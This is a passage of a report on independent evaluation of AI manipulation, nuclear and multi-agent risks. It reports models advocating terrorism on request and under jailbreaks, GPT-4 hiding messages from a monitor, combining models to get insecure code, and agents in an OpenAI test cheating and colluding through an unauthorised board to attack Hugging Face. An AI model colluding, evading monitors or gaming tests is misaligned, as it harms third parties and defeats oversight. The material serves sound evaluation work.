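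|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from a comparison within one experiment, and the others come from a pooled analysis of three. 43 of the debaters were coached for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, showed how much each of their conversations had shifted opinion, and suggested what the AI would have said in their place. They made 54% more checkable claims afterwards, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

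The AI did lose its lead over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to a human pace and length. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. With these limits, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from volume. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could barely tell which partners had told them falsehoods.

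The last experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

A September 2026 follow-up found that, among the 2,782 people who responded again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation. The 2025 study had found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. The effect of a single conversation appears to mostly fade within a year. People use chatbots repeatedly, but nobody has yet shown whether the effects of those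 conversations accumulate.

There are other reasons to be cautious about applying these results to the real world. Participants were paid to hold a text conversation with a stranger, typically for 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a persuader whom the audience knows and trusts may do better than the strangers in the experiment, and that speech may differ from text. Both studies also measure how well models persuade when instructed to, so they reveal little about how often a released model would try to change someone's mind unasked, or by what means.

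### Tests without human subjects

No ethics board would approve an experiment that tried to persuade people to join a terrorist group. So a tester who wants to know how a model handles a request to do this needs a substitute for the human participant.

FAR.AI worked with academic psychologists and political scientists to build the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which tests whether a model will try to persuade a user (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025, *It's the Thought that Counts*). The test instructs one model to persuade a user of a statement. A second model plays the user and starts with a belief between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale, so it always disagrees at first. A third model reads the conversation and judges whether the latest message attempts to persuade, and a separate check identifies refusals. The statements cover 600 topics, divided equally among harmless facts, harmless opinions,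 controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control over AI, and plainly harmful acts.

Many open and proprietary models frequently tried to persuade the simulated user of harmful things. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining ISIS. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini presented randomly attacking pedestrians with a wrench as a possible wake-up call for society. Models became more willing after a jailbreak. Kowal and colleagues report that models always refuse direct requests for help on these topics, so the safeguards covered assistance with a crime better than advocacy for it.

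The test ignores whether the simulated user is persuaded, and Kowal and colleagues have good reasons for this. Many researchers dispute that a language model responds to persuasion as a person would. A failed attempt can also matter, because the same message may work on someone more vulnerable, and a model can send it to millions of people at almost no cost.

Other automated tests do score success. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one model tries to get money out of another, and in MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a particular word. Both tests produce a clear score, but they measure how models influence other models.

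The FAR.AI test can show whether a developer's safeguards stop a model from advocating something terrible on request. The code is public, and the test is cheap enough to run on every release. It does not measure whether the model's arguments actually persuade people. It also reveals little about whether a model would manipulate people on its own initiative, because it openly instructs the model to persuade. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for their topics on human control, where the more worrying scenario is a model that quietly builds trust over a long period.

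Even its measure of willingness depends on how realistic the simulated user is. When Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial conversations alongside their real ones, manipulative tactics appeared more often in the artificial ones under both kinds of steering. They attributed this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. A rate from simulation is therefore useful for comparing two models under identical conditions, but a poor estimate of what users will encounter.

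### How many people a trial needs

Measuring efficacy takes human participants, and the number depends heavily on the question. For a trial with two equal groups, a standard approximation is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where

- n is the number of people in each group
- σ is the standard deviation, which describes how widely people's answers vary
- δ is the smallest difference in average answers that the trial should detect
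- 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none
- 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ

Suppose answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, and the tester wants to detect a difference (δ) of 2 points. Then n = 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 4 = 2,450 people in each group. Because δ is squared, halving it quadruples the number of people. By the same formula, detecting effects of the size found in the two Hackenburg studies would require trials of very different sizes.

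| Difference to detect | Size (points) | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| A persuasive AI and a neutral chat | 12.9 | 59 |
| Two versions of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 | 800 |
| The worked example | 2 | 2,450 |
| A model and one with ten times the training compute | 1.59 | 3,900 |
| A model with and without personal details about the user | 0.43 | 53,000 |

Sixty people per group are enough to show that a chatbot can persuade, which is already well known. A tester of new models wants to know whether this one is more persuasive than the last, and that difference may well be 2 points or less, too small to detect reliably with groups of that size.

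Testers need fewer people if they ask for participants' views before the conversation and adjust for them. This multiplies the required number by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the earlier and later answers. With a correlation of 0.8, the requirement falls from 2,450 people to about 880. Hackenburg and colleagues made this adjustment in 2026 and collected roughly 1,000 conversations for each group of human persuaders. Their estimate of the AI's lead over elite debaters had a 95% confidence interval from 3.1 to 6.1 points, which is precise enough that they would usually have detected a true difference of 2 points.

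Without the adjustment, comparing a new model with its predecessor requires 4,900 participants. The predecessor has to be retested alongside the new model because different participants or issues could shift the scores by more than 2 points. At the 2026 study's rate of £12 an hour, paying participants for 20-minute sessions would cost about £20,000, which is small compared with the salaries of a specialist team.

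Time is the tighter limit. The 2025 study recruited an average of about 480 participants a day, including any pauses between its experiments. At that pace, recruiting 4,900 people would take about ten days, and SecureBio had four days for its whole assessment of GPT-6 Astra. A larger recruitment effort could go faster, but only if the chat platform, the questions and the ethical approval were all in place before the developer requested an assessment.

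The trial would cost more if it had to cover several domains and countries, as the Google DeepMind results suggest it should. Nine such comparisons would need 44,100 people, cost about £176,000 in participants' pay and take three months at the same pace, by which time the developer may have released another model. Running the full set before every release is therefore unrealistic. An evaluator could instead run automated tests of willingness on each new model and reserve human trials, in one or two domains, for models whose post-training has changed a lot.

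### Who does this work now

Google DeepMind has the most developed programme of the companies described here. It first published manipulation results in November 2025, in its safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro, and the March 2026 paper added the figures on propensity and the detailed breakdown by country. It has staff, its own tests and early access to the models, but it is not independent because the models are its own. The ethics committee for the experiments is also internal, though independent academics chair it. Akbulut and colleagues mention that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also refer to manipulation or related ideas in public documents, although OpenAI had already dropped persuasion from the risks its safety framework tracks.

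The UK AI Security Institute comes closest to being a specialist evaluator outside the companies. It has researchers who have worked on persuasion for years, a platform that can match thousands of participants with models or human persuaders, and no commercial stake in the results. But its published work on persuasion consists of research projects rather than assessments of successive models. Its 2025 and 2026 studies used different control groups and different mixes of prompts, so comparing them can't show a trend. The newest OpenAI model in the 2026 study was GPT-5.4, which was out of date by the time SecureBio and Irregular were testing GPT-6 Astra. We found no published persuasion result from the institute that could have influenced a decision to release a model.

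The institute could fix this fairly easily by running the same trial on each major model and publishing the score. It would still withhold most of its transcripts from outsiders, partly because they contain personal data and partly because someone could use transcripts marked with their persuasive effect to train a more persuasive model. It has released the data and code behind its results, so others can check the statistics.

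University researchers contribute much of the expertise. Ben Tappin of the London School of Economics and Luke Hewitt of Stanford worked on both of the institute's studies, and David Rand, who has been at MIT and Cornell, worked on the 2025 study and on FAR.AI's test. The people who know how to do this work seem to be few and closely connected. As academics, they have no standing arrangement to test models before release. The institute funded the 2026 study.

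FAR.AI has its own test and is independent enough to use it. If it published results for each new model, it would start a specialist record on propensity. It would still have nothing on efficacy, and persuasion is only one application of its speciality.

Transluce reportedly presented risk scenarios to the Code's signatories in March 2026. That meeting, the third of its kind with the European Commission, discussed how companies should identify scenarios of harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Scenarios are useful because a manipulation score, like a biology score, needs a threat model. But they don't test whether a model can cause the harm they describe, and no series of manipulation tests by Transluce was found.

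As of October 2026, this report had found no specialist independent evaluator for manipulation that met the five tests, although an EU contract for work on the subject might help create one. Any such evaluator would also want evidence from after release, because a paid conversation with a stranger does not closely resemble months of ordinary use. At their next meeting, on 17 July, the signatories discussed using information about how models behave in the real world to complement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Developers hold most of that information, so an outside evaluator would again need their permission to see it.

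## Nuclear and radiological risk

Writing test questions about nuclear weapons and publishing the answers may break the law, whereas testers of manipulation can do both, although they are short of time and access. The best-qualified nuclear tester is therefore a government body, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear warheads. It has tested several of Anthropic's models, and the results are secret.

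The domain covers two threats that differ greatly in scale. A nuclear weapon releases energy through a chain reaction in fissile material (certain forms of uranium and plutonium), and a single weapon can destroy a city. A radiological device scatters radioactive material without a chain reaction, for instance with ordinary explosives in a "dirty bomb", and would mainly cause contamination, fear and an expensive clean-up. Sabotage of a nuclear power plant could contaminate a much larger area.

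An AI system might help someone build a nuclear weapon by explaining the science, speeding up a state's engineering work or helping thieves plan how to get the material. A radiological device involves much less science, so a model would mostly help with planning how to obtain a radioactive source.

### The materials argument

Nuclear security has physical barriers that biology and cybersecurity lack, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026). An attacker is mainly short of material, not knowledge. Applied to a small group, such as a terrorist organisation, the argument has five premises:

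1. Nobody can cause a nuclear explosion without fissile material.
2. A small group can't produce this material, so it has to steal or buy it.
3. States keep the material in heavily guarded facilities.
4. Enough is already public about crude devices that a model adds little by explaining them.
5. A model does little to help anyone obtain the material.

If all five premises hold, frontier AI adds little to the risk that a small group will set off a nuclear weapon. The first premise follows from physics, and the second is nearly as certain, because producing fissile material takes reactors or enrichment plants. The third is broadly true, though physical security varies between countries.

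The fourth argument is only partly right. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) accepts that a non-state group might build a crude device from public information, though probably not a modern weapon. But a group with the right documents can still make mistakes, and a model that caught them would make the group more likely to succeed once it had the nuclear material.

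Scarce material keeps the risk low, but technical knowledge still affects it. The risk is the chance that a group obtains the material multiplied by the chance that it can then build a working device. Suppose, for illustration, that the first chance is 1 in 10,000 in a given year and the second is 20%. The yearly risk is then 2 in 100,000. If a model raises the second chance to 60%, the risk triples to 6 in 100,000. If a device would cause $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage rises by $40 million a year.

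The fifth premise is the weakest. Case Lackner and Kara start from the same shortage of material and conclude that testers should ask whether a model can help an attacker get past a facility's security. Their paper draws on two online meetings between nuclear security experts and AI developers in July and October 2025, and on separate consultations. Participants expected models to help most with choosing a target and planning, because so much technical information about nuclear sites is already public that most people couldn't digest it, though a model might. They expected less help during the attack itself, since attacking the highest-risk sites would probably require someone to be physically present. Some doubted that the newest models add much, because older software can also sift large amounts of data.

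Both documents predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026. Some barriers around nuclear material are digital, so better hacking tools weaken the third premise as well as the fifth. Facilities can limit the damage by disconnecting their most critical controls from outside networks, a standard precaution that the Frontier Model Forum describes.

The Forum suggests that it may be better to stress-test the security of nuclear sites than the capabilities of AI models. This conclusion is convenient for the Forum's members, who develop the models, and the Forum funded the workshops behind Case Lackner and Kara's paper. But Case Lackner and Kara have a good reason for placing most of the burden on the nuclear side. Anyone can disable the safeguards on an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves, so nuclear sites have to prepare for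 attackers with capable models whatever the leading companies do.

The materials argument doesn't work for radiological devices. Hospitals and factories use radioactive sources every day, generally under much lighter guard than weapons material. In 1987, scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took a radioactive source from an abandoned clinic without knowing what it was. It contaminated about 250 people, four of whom died. Case Lackner and Kara note that the same questions about security apply to sites holding highly radioactive sources, but they left these sources out to keep their project manageable.

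However, easier access to radiological material doesn't by itself make AI more dangerous. The scavengers in Goiânia caused serious harm without any expertise. If people can already do that without advice, a model's advice adds less. A radiological incident would also probably cause far smaller losses than a nuclear explosion.

States are another exception. A state can build its own reactors and enrichment plants to make the material it lacks, and a model might help with the engineering. The state might also want help buying restricted equipment or evading nuclear safeguards, the inspections meant to detect when a country diverts civilian material to weapons. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a summary of a WIRED article, repeats the counterargument that North Korea got the bomb without a chatbot. North Korea's success shows that a determined state can manage without AI, but AI might still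 save such a state time.

In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic defined the higher CBRN weapons threshold in its safety framework as substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme. It judged that current models fell short of this threshold. The card includes pages of results supporting that judgement for biology, but no results for nuclear weapons.

### Why outsiders can hardly test weapons knowledge

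Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain nuclear information is secret from the moment it exists, an arrangement often called "born secret". Most other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. This nuclear information, called Restricted Data in the Act, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified.

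The definition doesn't depend on who produced the information. In 1979, a federal court temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, although its author said he had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the law can silence private citizens in this way. It is even less clear how the law applies to AI-generated text.

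Private evaluators without security clearance can't see the classified facts they would need to grade a model's answers, so they may be unable to tell whether a confident, detailed answer about weapon design is dangerous or a plausible mistake. If the answer is correct, they may be holding Restricted Data. Evaluators with clearance could grade the answers properly but would need the government's permission to publish.

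Even a summary score can reveal sensitive information. If a laboratory announced that a public model had correctly answered 90% of the laboratory's classified questions, readers would learn that the model was usually right on those subjects, and anyone with an account could ask it about them. Biology evaluators can limit this problem by describing their questions only in general terms, but a classified test may require keeping the score secret too.

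In 2024, OpenAI recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear topics to question a version of its o1 model that had not been trained to refuse requests. They used no classified information or Restricted Data, so they could judge whether o1 was good at open nuclear science but not whether it had worked out something secret. OpenAI acknowledged that a full assessment would require the Department of Energy's involvement.

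The law is much less of a barrier to testing for radiological devices. The sources that hospitals use are generally not fissile, so most information about them falls outside Restricted Data, although other rules protect security plans for particular sites. Scale Labs has shown that an outsider can do some of this work using only unclassified information. Its FORTRESS test, which measures a model's safeguards rather than its knowledge, contains 1,010 prompts written by experts, of which 500 are public. One of its three domains covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Each prompt has a harmless counterpart to check whether a model also refuses legitimate questions.

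Testers must also keep their own work from helping an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* releases material only after expert review, partly because publication could draw attention to a dangerous idea that few people had considered. Case Lackner and Kara found few experts in both nuclear security and frontier AI, so there are few possible reviewers.

### The nuclear agency's work with Anthropic

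NNSA can avoid the secrecy problem because its staff already hold the classified knowledge. It began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret computing environment in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in such an environment. Claude 3 Sonnet had already been public for about a month, so the tests could not affect its initial release. NNSA later tested successive Claude models, according to Briefly. Anthropic's February 2026 system card dates the formal partnership to February 2024 rather than April, possibly because the agreement came before the first test.

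After a year of testing, the partners began building a safeguard. NNSA listed signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list's secrecy level low enough for Anthropic to use it. Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones.

NNSA and Anthropic then had to check the classifier, but NNSA couldn't share classified information and Anthropic didn't want to expose its users' conversations. They used artificial prompts instead, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and NNSA checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic refined the classifier after this feedback, and they repeated the process.

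Anthropic announced the results on 21 August 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

These percentages imply that about 73% of the prompts in Anthropic's test were weapons prompts. All the errors were missed weapons prompts, so their share of the set was (100 − 96.2) / (100 − 94.8). If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and zero false alarms in 80 prompts is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to almost 4%.

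That uncertainty matters because real attempts to build a weapon are rare. If 100,000 conversations touch on nuclear subjects and ten of them are real attempts, the classifier would catch nine or ten. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag about 1,000 innocent conversations, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. A second check can clear most of the innocent conversations, so the classifier is still useful, but its 96% accuracy can't be used to predict how often a flag is right in ordinary use.

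Anthropic saw false alarms after it began running the classifier on some of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations about the news. A second system that summarised groups of flagged conversations identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught harmful prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but prompts from professional testers may be easier to detect than those of someone trying to avoid attention.

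The accuracy figures measure how well a filter works, so they don't show how much Claude could help someone build a weapon if the filter failed. NNSA's own tests address that question, but the results remain secret.

### What developers report

Later Claude system cards contain little about nuclear or radiological risk. In the February 2026 card, Anthropic said that it ran no internal tests for these risks and relied on NNSA. Its 2025 safety framework had set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but by July 2026 the weapons thresholds in its Claude Opus 5 card covered only chemical and biological weapons.

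| Model | Date | Nuclear and radiological testing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 2024 | Nine specialists, using only unclassified information |
| Amazon Nova Premier | 2025 | Nemesys Insights, as outside auditor for all CBRN risks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | NNSA, with no published results |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Summary lists chemical and biological weapons, but not nuclear |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | No nuclear or radiological heading |

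Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 don't establish that NNSA stopped testing, because a developer can leave a secret test out of a public document. But the headings in the Opus 5 card don't show whether anybody tested the model for nuclear risk, while the card covers biological tests in detail. OpenAI has moved nuclear and radiological risk from its tracked categories to its research categories.

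Nemesys Insights comes closest to a private evaluator for nuclear and radiological risk. Amazon's report on Nova Premier named two independent auditors, METR and Nemesys Insights, the latter for CBRN risks. This shows that a developer could find a private firm willing to cover nuclear risk, but not that the firm had nuclear specialists on permanent staff or access to classified answers. No public series of its nuclear assessments of successive models has been found. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), another developer had experts put open-ended radiological and nuclear questions to a model alongside biological ones. Such exercises can find obvious problems, but using a separate panel for each model doesn't produce results that can be compared across models.

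National laboratories also use AI models for work that can look like testing. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to provide model access to about 15,000 laboratory scientists, including some working to secure nuclear materials and reduce the risk of nuclear war. OpenAI researchers with security clearance would review some uses and advise on safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. The agreement did not call for a published assessment of the models, though scientists who use a model every day may notice dangerous abilities.

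Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) describes a test of how models reason about nuclear policy. Scale AI built the test with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A model that gives reckless advice to a government in a crisis is a serious concern, but the test doesn't measure whether a model could help someone obtain or build a nuclear weapon.

### Whether secret government testing is enough

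The NNSA is a state laboratory that keeps its results secret. It falls short of being a specialist evaluator only because the public can't check its findings, and perhaps also because it doesn't regularly see models before release.

Anthropic can't fully check the work either, because NNSA gives it only high-level metrics and guidance to protect classified information. Anthropic must decide how to respond without seeing which answers alarmed the testers. The classifier is good evidence that this arrangement can still work, because NNSA turned its secret findings into a list that Anthropic could use. Outsiders would find it much harder to assess a finding that led to no visible safeguard.

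Recent US policy doesn't require even partial disclosure, such as the model's name and the test date. Under the voluntary framework the White House completed by early August 2026, neither the government nor a company has to publish results or say whether it took part, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. The framework's standards are also confidential.

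Nuclear risk testing of other American developers' models is less visible. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements. But CAISI's core work concerns cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, so an agreement with CAISI doesn't imply that a model is tested for nuclear risk. NNSA could be testing other developers' models in secret. In October 2024, a presidential memorandum directed the Department of Energy to develop rapid, systematic tests for nuclear and radiological risk, but outsiders can't tell how widely the department uses them.

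Relying on one agency also makes testing vulnerable to political disputes. In March 2026, a month after Anthropic described its partnership with NNSA as current, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over autonomous weapons. President Trump and his defence secretary planned to phase out the government's use of Anthropic's tools within six months. NNSA can test a model without adopting it, but a voluntary partnership is harder to maintain while Anthropic and the government are in court.

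A private evaluator could take over the work that requires the least secret information. Using invented sites and public information, it could test whether models help people plan the theft of radioactive sources, and whether safeguards still work when someone disguises the request. The FAR.AI consortium may do some of this under its European contract, which combines nuclear and biological risk. The evaluator could also work with cyber specialists such as Irregular, since the same abilities threaten nuclear sites and other infrastructure. It would still have to leave the most sensitive questions about weapon design to a government.

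Developers outside the United States may have no government able to test their models for nuclear risk. Britain, France and China have their own weapons scientists and could set up something like NNSA's programme, but most countries can't. US secrecy law would make it difficult to share an American answer key with them, and sharing it might also conflict with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars nuclear powers from helping other countries make nuclear weapons. A developer in one of those countries can remove nuclear material from its training data or block suspicious requests, but it may have nobody qualified to check whether the model can still provide dangerous information.

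## Risks from many AI agents interacting

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as email or a web browser, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Two agents can interact when, for example, one shops for a customer and the other sells for a business. Testing how agents interact requires several models at once, sometimes from competing companies. It requires no secrets, unlike testing for nuclear risk, where secrecy is the main obstacle.

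*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) warned that developers were building and testing AI systems in isolation even though the systems would soon interact. Its 44 co-authors include researchers from universities, AI companies and two evaluators, FAR.AI and Apollo Research. The paper leaves out any risk that arises in essentially the same way with a single system. This domain therefore includes two agents that each stay within their own spending limit but together empty a shared account, but not an agent that deletes the wrong file.

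### Three ways for safe agents to fail together

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by what the agents are trying to achieve and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. In one experiment, researchers trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to pull to the right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to pull to the left, following Indian rules. A third model described traffic scenes to both. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this extra training failed in two. Each model would pass a test on the rules it had learned. The experiment is small and the researchers chose rules that were bound to clash, so it illustrates how this failure works but can't show how often it would happen on real roads.

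*Conflict* happens when agents with different goals end up with an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and no worse for the rest. Suppose five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to 100 tonnes. If each takes 10 tonnes a month, the lake refills every time. If each takes 15, only 25 tonnes remain, which double to 50, and the agents catch all of them the next month. Each agent has then caught 25 tonnes in total, but would have caught 30 after three months by taking 10 a month.

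In GovSim, a test that Hammond and colleagues describe, 15 language models had to manage a shared fishery, a pasture and industrial pollution. The best models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. GovSim dates from 2024, so this figure is weak evidence about current models.

*Collusion* is cooperation between agents that ought to compete or work separately. In 2017, German petrol stations began to adopt algorithms that adjusted prices using data on competitors, past prices and the weather. According to research that Hammond and colleagues cite, this raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with any competition. The margins strongly suggest collusion but don't prove it. Such algorithms can collude without being told to, because each can learn separately that high prices are profitable. Inspecting a single station's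 algorithm would reveal a program designed to earn more money, which is legal.

Better models will probably miscoordinate less, since they communicate better. But Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict and collusion could get worse, because in both cases the agents' goals clash with what people want, and more capable agents pursue their goals more effectively. More capable models are also better at hiding what they tell each other. In one experiment, GPT-4 passed secret messages to another model while an AI monitor watched 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. Testers therefore can't assume that agents' messages mean only what they appear to mean.

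People can also combine models on purpose. Someone who wants insecure code can give the difficult parts to a capable model with strict safeguards and the openly harmful parts to a weaker model without them. Claude 3 Opus and a jailbroken Llama 2 together produced such code 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for single models, so a test of Claude alone would have missed this risk.

### Microsoft's simulated market

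*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, October 2025) presents an artificial market in which language models act for both customers and businesses. For example, if a customer wants empanadas from a restaurant with free parking, the customer's agent searches for restaurants, asks their agents about menus and prices, receives offers and pays for one. The team, mostly from Microsoft, used up to 100 customers and 300 businesses and repeated each experiment five times.

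The researchers scored each purchase by how much the customer gained:

U = V × F − P

where

- U is the customer's gain, in dollars
- V is what the order is worth to the customer, set at twice its average price
- F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't
- P is the price paid

If the meal costs $20 on average, V is $40. An agent that finds everything for $18 leaves its customer $22 better off, while one that pays $15 at a restaurant without the parking leaves its customer $15 worse off.

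When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. With a more realistic search tool, increasing the number of results from three to 100 cut that gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Every model also favoured the first offer it received, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time. This does little harm to a single customer if the first offer is good enough, but if all customers' agents do it, businesses gain more from answering quickly than from lowering prices or improving their food.

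*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) claims that single-agent evaluations cannot predict such group dynamics. That is too strong for this bias, which a tester could discover by sending one agent three equally good offers in different orders. It is harder to predict how much damage the bias does once businesses adapt to it. Bansal and colleagues didn't measure that either, because the agents in their market did not learn from past sales. For the same reason, their market is poorly suited to studying the kind of collusion seen at German petrol stations, which takes repeated dealings to develop.

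### Agents left running for two weeks

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied a less controlled setting. They gave six agents email accounts, chat channels, permanent storage and broad control over their own virtual computers. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail, and the team wrote up eleven cases.

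Many of the cases involve a person misleading a single agent, but one clearly involves agents interacting. A researcher told two agents, neither of which the researcher owned, to reply to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models process. They started with a question about how agents coordinate and went on to design their own coordination protocol. One of them also scheduled a task to check for new messages indefinitely.

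The nine-day exchange cost little because it used only 60,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel. It is still worrying that an outsider started it with one ordinary request and neither agent ended it. Agents that spend money or send emails could do much more damage in the same time.

Such loops are not inevitable. The team tried three other ways of starting one. In the first, the agent checked its files for a few minutes and stopped. In the second, it handed the job to two background programs that would never finish. In the third, two agents talked for about six minutes before one ended the conversation. The team got the idea for these trials from an apparent loop between two agents, but a person turned out to have been prompting them every few messages.

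Shapira and colleagues describe their work as exploratory. It shows that these failures can happen, but one or a few attempts at each are too few to establish how often they occur. An evaluator could turn the cases into standard scenarios and run each one many times on successive models.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. But about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

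This was collusion in Hammond and colleagues' sense, because the agents cooperated where their developer wanted no cooperation. METR found that together the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others.

The incident is strong evidence that the risk is real, but it isn't a clear example of agents that are safe alone. Many had started looking for ways to cheat on the test before they found each other. A test of single agents might have caught that, but it could not have shown hundreds of agents dividing up the work. A test with a group of four probably wouldn't have shown it either, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and only a small share used the message board. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major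 warning shot".

OpenAI let outsiders examine the incident. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at the company between 29 July and 16 August. They received about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. METR took no fee, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

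OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from the cases METR points out. METR also admits that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

Investigators of an incident start from a known harm and work back to its causes, while testers before release have to guess which harm to look for but may still be able to prevent it. Investigators may also have more time. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether copies of a model colluded and whether training had rewarded the misbehaviour, and it accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

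Some of the agents in the July attack ran on an OpenAI model that was still internal. An evaluator who first sees a model a few days before its release would come too late for an accident like this one.

### How many groups there are to test

Even with early access, a tester has to choose which agents to put together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose a tester has ten models and five scenarios, and runs each scenario 30 times because results vary. Testing the models singly takes 10 × 5 × 30 = 1,500 runs. For groups, the number of possible combinations is

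G = (n + k − 1)! / (k! × (n − 1)!)

where

- G is the number of different groups
- n is the number of models
- k is the number of agents in a group, which may include several copies of one model
- ! means multiplying a number by every smaller whole number down to 1

With ten models in groups of four, G is 715, so the same scenarios and repeats take 107,250 runs. An eleventh model would add 286 groups and 42,900 runs, compared with 150 runs to test it alone.

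Cutting the repeats would save work but make rare failures easier to miss. Even with 30 repeats, a tester has a 74% chance of missing a failure that occurs in 1% of runs. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote Hammond and colleagues' report, told NPR that widening a test from a single model to a system and then to several agents adds "a lot more sources of variance", and she called the result "a mess".

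A tester can reduce the number of groups in several ways, and each misses something.

| Which groups to test | Groups | Runs | What the tester could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every group of four | 715 | 107,250 | Failures that need larger groups |
| Only groups of four different models | 210 | 31,500 | Collusion between copies of one model |
| Every pair | 55 | 8,250 | Failures that need three or more agents |
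| Groups of four drawn from four models, one per developer | 35 | 5,250 | Differences between models from the same developer |
| Four copies of the same model | 10 | 1,500 | Clashes between different models |
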